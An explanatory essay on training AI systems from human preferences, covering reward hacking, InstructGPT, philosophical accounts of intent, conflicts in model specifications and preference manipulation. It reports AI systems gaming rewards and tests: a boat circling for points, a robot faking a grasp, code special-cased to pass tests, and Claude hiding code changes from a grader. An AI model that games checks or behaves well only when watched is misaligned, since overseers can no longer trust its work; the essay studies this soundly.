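# Intention policies: training AI to match human intent without a hand-written reward, and why the result is hard to verify

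## From written rewards to training on human preferences

An intention policy is a rule for choosing an AI system's actions, trained so that the system does what a person intends. Developers train it using human judgements of the system's behaviour instead of a hand-written measure of success. The phrase is a descriptive label with no standard source, and researchers mostly write about intent alignment, policy alignment or the intended policy. The large AI assistants have all gone through some version of this training. The case for it rests on several assumptions that can be judged separately.

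In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, a *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a simulated robot, an action is a set of forces at the joints. For a language model, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the answer. Today the policy is a neural network with too many adjustable settings for anyone to write by hand. A *reward function* gives a number to each situation, action or answer, and training adjusts these settings to increase the total.

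The reward function for a board game is easy to write, since a win can count as one and a loss as zero, but a reward for household chores is harder to write. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear how to express "scrambled" in those terms.

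What developers did instead was *reward engineering*: write a formula, train on it, look at the behaviour, adjust the formula and repeat until the behaviour looks right. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes a small specimen, a reward for making a one-legged simulated robot do a backflip. In words, the code computes

$$\text{backward spin} \times (1 + 0.3\,\text{height} + 0.1\,\text{motor power} + 0.05\,\text{backward speed})$$

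The hand-written formula rewards the robot for spinning backwards, with more reward when it is high off the ground. This produces a backflip, although no term in the formula represents one. The formula took two hours to write, and the researchers thought the resulting flip was much less elegant than the one they got by asking a person which attempts looked better.

### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known failure of a written reward. In the motorboat racing video game CoastRunners, most people understand that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and progress round the course earns nothing directly. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark and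 trained a policy on the score.

The resulting policy steered the boat into an isolated lagoon and drove it in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. The policy scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

The learning algorithm worked correctly here, and a stronger one would presumably have circled more efficiently. The score was also reasonable, because the game's designers made it for people, who already know what a race is for.

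DeepMind (2020) explains the CoastRunners case in terms of reward shaping, which means giving small rewards on the way to a goal because the final outcome alone provides too little to learn from. Shaping is safe when the bonuses are "potential-based", meaning roughly that each bonus equals the change in some rating of the boat's situation. The bonuses then add up to zero when the boat returns to its starting point. The CoastRunners targets gave a reward again on every lap, so going in circles became the best policy.

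Rewarding only new progress could fix this particular score. But the designer would first have to notice that the score doesn't match the intent, and for a task like answering a question helpfully, there may be no formula that does. OpenAI listed several possible solutions, including human feedback, a very small amount of which might have stopped the boat from circling.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

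Six months later, OpenAI and DeepMind published a method built on that idea. Christiano and colleagues collected *preference feedback*, meaning judgements of which of two behaviours is better. The *evaluator* (here a person, in later systems often a program) watches two clips of one to two seconds each and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. The team asked for comparisons because people compared clips much more consistently than they gave absolute scores. An evaluator can also judge a backflip without knowing how to control the robot.

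Earlier researchers had trained simpler systems in this way. Extending the method to more complex systems was impractical because reinforcement learning with neural networks can take thousands of hours of experience, and nobody can watch it all. A second network, called a *reward model*, therefore learns to predict the evaluator's preferences and supplies the reward. Three processes run at the same time. The policy acts, and a standard algorithm updates it to raise the predicted reward. The system selects pairs of clips, favouring those for which several copies of the reward model make conflicting predictions, and sends them to the evaluator. The reward model trains on all the answers so far.

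A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects rewards to choices. Add up the predicted reward over each clip and call the totals $R_1$ and $R_2$. The predicted probability that the evaluator prefers the first clip is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If the reward model gives two clips equal total rewards, the evaluator has a predicted 50 percent chance of choosing either one. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to 73 percent, and a lead of three raises it to 95 percent. Chess ratings convert point differences into chances of winning in a similar way. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The team also assumed a 10 percent chance that the evaluator answers at random, since people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

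To measure success, the researchers first tested the method on tasks whose true reward they knew but withheld from the system. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each. The method equalled or beat ordinary training on some games, but with human feedback it never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Evaluators gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the system's interactions with its environment.

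Training the backflip took 900 comparisons and under an hour of human time, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. Contractors in the other experiments needed three to five seconds per comparison, so 900 comparisons in under an hour is plausible. But the authors gave the backflip feedback themselves, and because there was no true reward to compare against, watching the video was the only way to check the result.

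The learned reward also had gaps. When the comparisons all came from the beginning of training, the policy for the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which produced endless rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training fixed this. OpenAI also reported a robot hand that only looked, from the camera's angle, as if it were grasping an object. A policy could therefore still exploit errors in its reward, as in the boat race, even though a network fitted to human answers had replaced the written formula.

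### From robots to instructions

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly set out to create agents that behave as the user intends, and they define a solution as a policy that produces such behaviour. They propose that a reward model learn what the user wants and that reinforcement learning then train a policy to achieve it. If the agent doesn't behave as intended, developers can check the reward model and the policy separately for the fault.

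The proposal assumes that a model can learn user intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues support the first assumption by pointing out that most humans learn what others want. As an exception to the second, they note that judging a bare yes or no may be as hard as working out the answer, unless an explanation comes with it. They set aside the question of whose preferences should count, and they warn that success is not guaranteed.

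Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and called the result InstructGPT. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next piece of text on web pages, which is a different objective from doing what a user asks. The new training had three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave up to 36 comparisons per prompt, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning tuned the policy against the reward model on 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

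That last step included a penalty for moving away from the *reference policy*, the model as it stood after imitation. Without such a penalty, a policy can drift towards answers that the reward model scores too highly.

Labellers preferred the answers of the full-size InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons. Both models have 175 billion parameters (the adjustable settings of the network). Labellers even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, the rate of invented information fell from 41 to 21 percent. The reinforcement learning step took less than 2 percent of the computation used to train GPT-3.

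Ouyang and colleagues aimed to train models to act in accordance with the user's intention. But their labellers, about 40 contractors, had to infer from a prompt what an unknown customer had wanted, and the researchers acknowledge that these guesses could be wrong. Any two labellers agreed about 73 percent of the time. The 85 percent preference rate also comes from labellers' judgements, so it shows that the model suits evaluators well, but is only indirect evidence that it suits users. A separate group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. That rules out a fit to the quirks of particular individuals, but the second group also had to guess what customers wanted.

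The written guidance for labellers also affected the model's answers. When asked what happens if a cannonball is fired at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. The authors suspect that this happened because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, and labellers responded by favouring answers that hedge.

Some later methods drop the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. Developers in 2026 combine several training signals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes training the model towards the values in a written constitution and using crowd workers to select preferred answers. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists human feedback, answers that a program can verify and written scoring rubrics as sources of reward.

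### The argument in five premises

Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper, gave the usual definition of the goal in 2018: an AI system is aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. He called this property *intent alignment* on the podcast AXRP in 2021. The definition covers what the system is trying to do, not how well it succeeds. An assistant who buys apples for an employer, mistakenly believing the employer likes them, is still aligned in this sense. Christiano conceded that the definition is imprecise, partly because it is unclear what "trying" means for an AI system.

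Preference training works on behaviour, whereas intent alignment concerns what the behaviour aims at. Anyone who expects the training to deliver a policy that does what people intend, and who means to rely on that policy, needs five premises:

1. There is a definite enough intent to match.
2. Preference feedback carries that intent.
3. Developers can fit a policy to the feedback without an explicit reward.
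4. The fitted policy acts as intended in new situations.
5. People can check that it does.

InstructGPT is decent evidence that fitting a policy to human preferences works, at least when the policy is trained using a learned reward. It is weaker evidence that this works in new situations. The model followed some instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, although both were rare in its training data. However, Ouyang and colleagues showed this with selected examples and did not measure it.

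Suppose a developer tells a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, to make a failing test pass. The test checks that an invoice for 100 euros comes to 120 with tax, but the software returns 100. The agent can fix the tax calculation, add a line that returns 120 only for the test's input, or delete the test so that nothing fails.

The developer almost certainly wanted the repair but didn't say so. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning for language models, gives passing tests as a standard example of an automatic reward. Under such a reward, the repair and the special-case line get the same score, and a careless check would accept the deletion too. A human evaluator who looks only at the test results has the same problem. One who reads the code can prefer the repair, and a policy trained on such preferences may learn to repair bugs. But it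 may equally learn to repair them only where someone is likely to read the code. The two policies behave identically as long as someone always reads it.

Developers have seen versions of this in practice. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that in some training exercises Claude altered code and hid the changes from the automatic grader to get a passing mark. The company later gave its models records of those sessions and asked them to summarize the work, without asking directly about the hidden changes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned them 96.2 percent of the time.

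## What counts as a person's intent

The first premise requires people's intentions to be definite enough, across the tasks they might give an AI system, for a policy to match them or fail to. The developer with the failing invoice test is an easy case, because most programmers would have guessed what the developer wanted without asking. Whether intentions are definite enough across other tasks depends partly on what "intent" covers, and researchers have used the word for several different things.

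### Six things a system could match

Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) lists six possible targets. The table shortens his definitions and applies them to the invoice test. With only the original facts, nearly all of the targets lead to the same repair, so the last column adds a fact where one is needed to tell them apart.

| Target | The agent does what… | With the failing test, the agent… |
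|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the developer tells it to do | makes any change that gets the test to pass, including the special-case line |
| Expressed intentions | the developer means it to do | repairs the tax calculation |
| Revealed preferences | the developer's behaviour shows a preference for | adds the special-case line, if the developer has usually accepted such fixes |
| Informed preferences | the developer would want if rational and informed | corrects the test as well, if the tax rate has risen to 22 percent and the developer hasn't heard |
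| Interests | is objectively best for the developer | explains the bug and stops there, if the developer is a trainee who needs the practice |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this | declines, if the company is charging tax to customers who don't owe it |

The table doesn't list deleting the test. Even a literal reading of the instruction excludes it, because a deleted test doesn't pass.

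Gabriel uses King Midas to show the trouble with instructions. Midas got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. Matching intentions avoids this problem but requires a lot of background knowledge, because an agent would have to understand the culture, institutions and practices that give words their implied meaning.

Past behaviour is easier to record, but the same record can have many explanations. A developer who accepts special-case lines on Friday afternoons may prefer them or may be tired. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not a sufficient target. These preferences can be misinformed or harmful. They can also be adaptive, meaning that people learn to want only what they expect to get.

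The last three targets correct the developer's intent. Gabriel thinks some correction is necessary because intentions can be irrational, misinformed or unethical. He favours principles that leave room for a person's direction within limits. These flaws are a good reason not to build a system that only matches intent, but they don't count against the first premise, because even a fraudster's intent can be definite, and an agent that fixes the fraudster's invoices has matched it.

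Intent is therefore a narrower goal than ethical behaviour. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) describes alignment with instructions and intentions as a possible step towards alignment with values. The narrower goal is also easier to define. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice.

### Descriptions and plans

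The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an action is intentional under some descriptions and not under others. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* gives the example of someone who throws a baseball in the air and breaks a window. Throwing the ball and breaking the window may be a single act, intentional under the first description but not the second.

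Anscombe found the relevant descriptions by repeatedly asking "Why?" Here, the agent should edit the file to make the test pass, the test should pass so that invoices include tax, and invoices should include tax so that the company collects what it owes the state. The developer's instruction gave only the first of these purposes. The special-case line is wrong largely because it makes the test pass without helping invoices include tax.

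A person's intent covers the means as well as the final goal in the chain. The developer wanted the company to collect the right tax through a repaired calculation, so an agent that rewrote the whole billing system to correct the tax would also have missed the intent.

People foresee some results of their actions without intending them. In Anscombe's example, a man pumping water into the cistern of a house learns that the water is poisonous. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), he keeps pumping because someone pays him to. He doesn't intend to harm the inhabitants, although he does poison them intentionally and is presumably responsible for it. Similarly, the developer may foresee that correct invoices will bring complaints from customers without intending the complaints, so the agent hasn't failed if no one complains.

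Anscombe also rejected the idea that people can choose their intention by what they tell themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* recounts her scorn for the bomber who calls civilian deaths "accidental" because he privately directed his intention elsewhere. If killing civilians is the means to his end, he intends it, whatever he is thinking. This supports the first premise. Intent has a structure of means and ends that other people can partly work out, and a person can't change it afterwards by describing it differently.

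Michael Bratman treats intentions as plans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 1987 theory holds that even a person's strongest desire isn't enough for an intention, because a desire need not involve any commitment to act. An intention controls what the person does, tends to persist without reconsideration, and gives them a starting point for working out how to achieve it. At five o'clock the developer's strongest desire may be to go home, but they are committed to fixing the invoices. An agent that served the desire would choose the quickest change.

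Bratman adds that a rational person's intentions should be consistent with each other and with their beliefs, while desires need not be. The developer can want to release the software tonight and also want to run two days of checks first, but can't sensibly plan to do both. If Bratman is right, intentions are a more coherent target than desires. Some philosophers call the demand for consistency a myth, but the first premise doesn't depend on it. The premise requires only that people make plans that settle some matters.

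These plans are typically partial, and people fill them in as circumstances require. For example, on an order of three items at 99 cents each, rounding the 20 percent tax on each item gives 60 cents of tax, while rounding once on the total gives 59. The developer who asked for the fix may never have thought about rounding, in which case there is no fact about which figure they intended. Gabriel cites Bratman on this point and suggests that an AI system working at speed could face choices for which explicit intentions give incomplete guidance.

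So the first premise is true of the settled parts of a plan. If the person hasn't decided between 59 and 60 cents, the agent still has to print one of them, and neither can match an intention the person doesn't have. At most, we can ask that the agent's choice fit the rest of the plan.

### A particular outcome, or whatever the person would want

The developer may want invoices for 100 euros to total 120 after tax, or may want "whatever I would want here", with 120 as today's best guess. If the tax rate rises from 20 to 22 percent, an agent with the first aim keeps producing 120, while an agent with the second checks the current rate and produces 122, or asks.

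Gabriel notes that an intended outcome can refer directly to values or preferences, as when someone asks an AI to do what is best for everyone. Christiano's definition of intent alignment also refers directly to what the person wants, so his example assistant counts as aligned when it buys apples for someone it wrongly believes prefers them.

The second aim covers cases that nobody foresaw, including the rounding of three 99-cent items, but it requires the agent to predict what a person would say in a situation they are not in. Sometimes this hardly matters, because a developer shown both figures would probably pick whichever one tax law requires. In other cases, the answer depends on how and when someone asks. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, often in response to the choice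 in front of them, and may be unable to rank some options. If the developer can't rank a quick release against a more thorough check, the question of what the developer would want may have no answer for the agent to predict.

### Why people don't say what they intend

People state only part of what they intend, even when they know exactly what they want. The developer didn't tell the agent to leave the test file alone, not to email the customers, or not to hard-code the number 120. Nobody could list every such requirement. People rely on the listener to share their assumptions, and the more assumptions they share, the shorter the instruction can be.

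Unforeseen cases cause a different sort of gap. The developer stated their intent accurately when they wrote the test, because the tax rate was then 20 percent. More careful wording would not have told the agent what to do about a later change in the law, unless the developer had thought of it. Gabriel makes a similar point about behaviour, which reveals little about what people want in rare situations such as emergencies.

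People also change their minds. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. Alice did intend her first request, even though she later reversed it. The University of Notre Dame's *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* quotes Anscombe's remark that an intention can be complete even if the person changes their mind and does nothing to carry it out. Alice also formed the earlier intention in order to defeat the later one. Bratman's theory gives the earlier one some weight because plans are partly meant to resist reconsideration, but he also allows that people can revise their commitments.

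Finally, an AI system often serves several people. The developer wants the test to pass before the weekend, the finance department wants accurate accounts, customers want correct bills, and the company that built the agent has its own rules. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* asks whether only the user should count or whether developers should find ways to include everyone else the system affects. These parties may share no intention, even if each knows exactly what it wants. Asking each of them to explain more fully would fill in anything they had left out, but it might only make their disagreement clearer.

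### Published specifications as stated intent

AI companies publish long documents on how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and use them in training and evaluation. These are among the most careful statements of intent in the field. The Model Spec even sorts its rules into five levels of authority, from "root" down to "guideline", so that the higher-level rule applies when two conflict. If documents written this carefully still have conflicts and gaps, a one-line request to a coding agent probably has them too.

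In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for these problems in models' behaviour. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to meet the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of about 300,000 requests.

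The team then checked answers from five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Three models from different companies judged the answers by majority vote. All five answers broke the spec, or were at best ambiguous, in 1.1 percent of 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1 percent of 1,000 scenarios on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. Zhang and colleagues reason that if five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them.

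The judges also often disagreed, with agreement of 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent wanted a home-schooling curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted an answer that left the topics out because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving them out sacrificed accuracy. The study also found gaps where the Model Spec, as the judges applied it, did not separate better answers from worse ones. When a user asked how to build self-defence weapons at home, all the OpenAI models refused, and the judges passed every answer, although some gave useful safety advice and others gave none.

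These percentages don't show how often conflicts come up in ordinary use, since the researchers designed the requests to force a trade-off. Disagreement between models is also only indirect evidence of a problem in the specification's text. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, point out that models may disagree because of differences in training or ability, and that outsiders don't know which version of a specification shaped which model. Looking for disagreement also misses any conflict that every model resolves in the same way.

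Xie and colleagues therefore examined the Model Spec itself, in the version released on 18 August 2026. They divided it into 405 rules, each with the conditions under which it applies and the behaviour it requires. They counted two rules as inconsistent only if the rules had the same level of authority and no behaviour could satisfy both in a concrete situation where both applied, even after allowing for exceptions and examples elsewhere in the document. Claude Opus 5 searched groups of related rules five times and reported 13 candidates. Two reviewers checked each candidate and upheld five.

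One of the five concerns code. A user pastes in a program that contains a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments, and wants only code back. Under one rule, the model must leave alone any text the user didn't ask it to change. Under another, code meant for use should typically run. The model breaks the first rule if it fixes the error and the second if it doesn't. In another case, a developer wants a bare translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" for a program to read, so the model must either add a comment the program can't use or pass on a falsehood without warning. The researchers reported all five cases to OpenAI, whose staff responded positively and began internal discussions.

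Five conflicts is few, given that 405 rules form more than 80,000 pairs. But the search covered only rules of equal authority, and there is no independent count of how many conflicts it missed. Most apparent conflicts turned out not to be real. When the researchers used the same groups of rules but didn't require the model to show that the context left the conflict unresolved, the model reported 221 candidates, of which three were real. Some of the confirmed conflicts are also debatable. The rule about running code includes the word "typically", which a sensible reader might take as enough of an exception.

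Rules can also conflict without any conflict in anyone's intent. The user who pasted in a program with a missing bracket almost certainly wants it to run, and so would want the bracket added. The translation case is harder because the developer may not have decided what the program should do with false sentences. *Mind the Gap* (2026), citing work by Buyl and colleagues, notes that where specifications conflict or don't cover a case, the outcome depends on the discretion of the people who rank answers and on the training algorithms. The trained policy will handle such cases in some consistent way, but it may be one that no one at the company chose.

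### Intent and hindsight

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (November 2026), Gerrit Großmann argues that nobody can observe an intention directly, and that the word can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the user would have endorsed. A person who dislikes a result can therefore nearly always find a sense in which it was unintended. People can then explain every failure as "misalignment", and no test could show that a system was aligned.

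Suppose the agent repairs the tax calculation, and the next morning a warehouse program that relied on the untaxed totals stops working and holds up 300 orders. The developer truthfully says they never intended this. If that is enough to show that the agent failed to match the developer's intent, nobody can judge whether it succeeded until all the consequences are known, and it isn't clear when that would be. Großmann's own example is an AI system that invents the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000. The system would have done well by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, anyone judging by consequences would have to retroactively call the system misaligned. Negligence law avoids this problem by judging conduct on what people could have known beforehand.

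*Intention* (Thompson, 1998) retells Anscombe's comparison of two shopping lists. A shopper goes round a store with a list, and a detective follows, writing down whatever goes into the basket. If the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the mistake is in the basket, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list. An intention is like the shopper's list, and people can use it to find mistakes in an action only if nobody changes it afterward to match what was done.

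Großmann is right about loose uses of "unintended", which are common. But the objection is about evidence, and it doesn't show that the developer had no definite intent on the day. The developer's plan linked the edited file to the correct tax before the agent started work, so a developer who later claims never to have wanted tax on the invoices is wrong. Hindsight distorts claims about intent where the plan was blank, as with the warehouse program, which no one had thought about. The aim of doing "whatever I would want here" is the most vulnerable to this distortion, because its content is hypothetical from the start.

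Großmann recommends setting the target in advance, which is easy in the invoice example. Before the agent runs, the developer can require that the software give the right total for fifty invoices the agent hasn't seen, that the test file stay unchanged, and that no other program's results change. If the agent meets all three conditions, it succeeds by the developer's *stated* intent, which may leave out things the developer wants. If the developer had left out the condition about other programs, the warehouse failure would count as an accident.

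The developer could instead choose the judges in advance. Three experienced programmers might review the change without knowing what happened afterwards and decide whether the developer would have accepted it, given what was known that day. Even "whatever I would want here" would then be testable, provided that the judges are competent and the agent can't fool them.

Großmann thinks that fixing a target in advance becomes a problem again for anything broader than a well-defined task, because someone has to choose among human values that conflict and change. He finds the idea of selecting principles through a fair process more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but says it moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process.

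### Norms for the role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow normative standards suited to its social role rather than any individual's preferences, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. They think a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. They suggest that such an assistant doesn't presume to know what a person wants, leaves hard choices to the person but helps them choose well, puts the person's deeper values ahead of a passing request, and respects other people.

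They also think developers already do something like this without describing it that way. A rater who compares two answers for helpfulness or truthfulness is judging whether an answer is good *of its kind*, not reporting a private wish. A machine can learn an approximate standard from these judgements.

This answers much of Großmann's objection, since a professional standard exists before the outcome and doesn't come from the person who is unhappy with that outcome. Competent programmers don't special-case a test to make it pass, and they mention it when a tax rate looks out of date. Such standards also help where people's plans leave something undecided. If the developer has no view on rounding, the agent can follow normal accounting practice and say so.

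However, a standard can overrule a real intention. Suppose the developer has a demonstration in ten minutes, knows what a special-case line is, and wants one. Ordinary good practice is against it, but the developer's intent is clear and harmless, so a good assistant would presumably comply and leave a note in the code. The ideal of a good assistant therefore still depends on what the person intends, and norms seem more useful as a supplement to intent than as a replacement for it. Someone also has to write the norms down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they can't give a definitive list and that society will have to decide collectively, and the Model Spec shows that even a careful list can contain rules that conflict.

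### Preferences that the system can change

So far the developer's wishes have stayed outside the agent's control. Carroll and colleagues study what happens when they don't. In their model a person's ratings depend on a state of mind, $\theta$, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the system's actions can alter. The total reward over $H$ steps is

$$R_{\theta}(\text{step } 1) + R_{\theta}(\text{step } 2) + \dots + R_{\theta}(\text{step } H)$$

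where each term is the rating that a person in state of mind $\theta$ would give to what the system did at that step and what came of it. The total is the usual one except for the subscript. Somebody has to decide *which* state of mind does the rating.

In their example, Bob's AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob hates them at first and rates the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. If each step is judged by Bob's state of mind at the time, three steps total +100, and converting him is the best policy whenever there are at least three steps. If only his final state of mind counts, a single step is enough to make converting him worthwhile.

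Using Bob's initial state of mind protects him only because he didn't start out as a conspiracy theorist. If he had, the best policy would keep him one and pull him back if he drifted away. Serving a person's initial wish can also make them miserable. Another character, Derek, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules, and each either permits influence that people would object to or is too cautious to be very useful. Some of the others use the state of mind the person would have had without the system, use one that the designer declares correct, or look only one step ahead. The strictest rules require the system to leave the person's development exactly as it would have been, or allow only actions that the person would rate at least as highly as doing nothing in every state of mind they could reach. Under these strictest rules,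 the system cannot act at all in Bob's case.

They suggest that preference training for language models resembles the rule that uses the final state of mind, because raters compare answers after reading them. A model could then gain by winning the rater over through flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out information. They acknowledge that the correspondence is loose, and they also list preference training under the rule that looks only one step ahead.

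The same numbers also fit a story in which the influence looks welcome, such as the system teaching Bob to enjoy difficult music he disliked at first. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure alone may not determine which influence is acceptable, so someone has to make a moral judgement. They remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of acceptable influence.

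Fixing the intent in advance worked well against hindsight, but it corresponds to the rule that uses the initial state of mind and shares that rule's weakness. The weakness hardly matters for an invoice that takes ten minutes to repair. It matters more in an example from Carroll and colleagues, where a therapy chatbot is trained on the present preferences of a user called Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would be likely to encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them without it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept preference matching for limited tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or doing maths homework, where people can usually say how they weigh cost against quality or time against comfort. They reject it for an assistant that works with someone across all parts of their life for long enough that the person can change.

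## What preference comparisons reveal about intent

The second premise is that preference feedback reveals a person's intent. This can fail because evaluators make mistakes, which developers can partly fix by choosing evaluators carefully and giving them more time. But it can also fail when evaluators see everything and have no biases, because a comparison only shows which of two things someone chose, and many different aims can lead to the same choices.

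### What perfect evaluators would reveal

Suppose the evaluators see everything that matters, know what they want, and choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. For two answers A and B with rewards $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, the formula from the 2017 paper becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

If repairing the tax calculation has a reward of 5 and adding the special-case line has a reward of 3, the gap is 2, and evaluators choose the repair 88 percent of the time. The formula also works backwards, so if evaluators choose the repair 88 percent of the time, the gap must be 2.

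Only the difference between two rewards affects the predicted choice, so rewards of 105 and 103 predict the same choices as any other pair where the first is 2 higher. Evaluators of language models normally compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt wouldn't change any predicted comparison. This is harmless if the policy only has to pick the best answer to the prompt it gets, but it matters if the policy can influence which prompts come next, because the comparisons don't show which situations are better to be in.

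The constant can make the wrong behavior optimal in tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe a task in which the agent loses one point per step until it arrives. If two points are added to every step, the agent gains one point per step instead. The total rewards of two clips of equal length rise by the same amount, so the predicted comparisons stay the same, but the best policy is now to avoid the goal forever. Knox and colleagues suspect that this is partly why researchers, including the 2017 team, have often given every task a fixed length.

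Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much comparisons can reveal about the reward. This is a question of *identifiability*, or whether unlimited data would single out the right answer. If evaluators may compare clips of any length, including a single step against nothing, their choices determine the reward of every step possible in the environment. If they compare only complete runs from the start, more than one reward fits their choices, but most of the ambiguity comes from the kind of reward shaping discussed with the boat race, which never changes the best policy.

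These results depend on evaluators making errors. An evaluator who always picks the better option reveals how the options rank but not how much better one is than another. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action earns 0 and a risky one has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11, but not if it is 9. In both cases, an evaluator who never errs ranks winning first, playing safe second and losing last, so comparing these outcomes never shows which action is better.

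If an evaluator errs as the formula predicts, their error rate reveals the size of the prize, because errors become rarer as the gap grows. But this evaluator would wrongly prefer playing safe to winning only about once in 60,000 comparisons with the larger prize and once in 8,000 with the smaller, so asking whether the gamble is worth taking would be far easier. Skalse and colleagues show that choices between gambles determine the reward, except for its scale and changes that don't affect the best policy.

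So comparisons from perfect evaluators could give a developer enough information to find the best policy for the environment where the comparisons took place, but none about events that are impossible there. If the coding agent has no access to email during training, no comparison shows how bad it would be to email every customer about the tax error. Skalse and colleagues note that if situations in deployment are very different from those in training, the learned reward in deployment will mostly depend on how the learning algorithm happens to generalise.

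Giving each answer a single score assumes that one number can represent a person's preference. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of a book on preference training, Lambert presents two AI-written poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Someone might like the rhymes in one and the jokes in the other, but a reward model has to combine these judgments into one score. Lambert also notes that preferences can shift as people label many examples in a row, and that the way choices appear on a screen can affect them.

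### Telling values from mistakes

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people tend to choose what they want, but the choices themselves can't confirm this. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this problem for human behaviour in general, which includes choosing between two answers.

They divide a person into a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. The developer who accepts special-case lines on Friday afternoons may want proper repairs but get tired. The developer may also want proper repairs from Monday to Thursday and special-case lines on Fridays, may want nothing in particular and act out of habit, or may want bad code every day and be very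 bad at getting it. All four explanations can fit the same behaviour.

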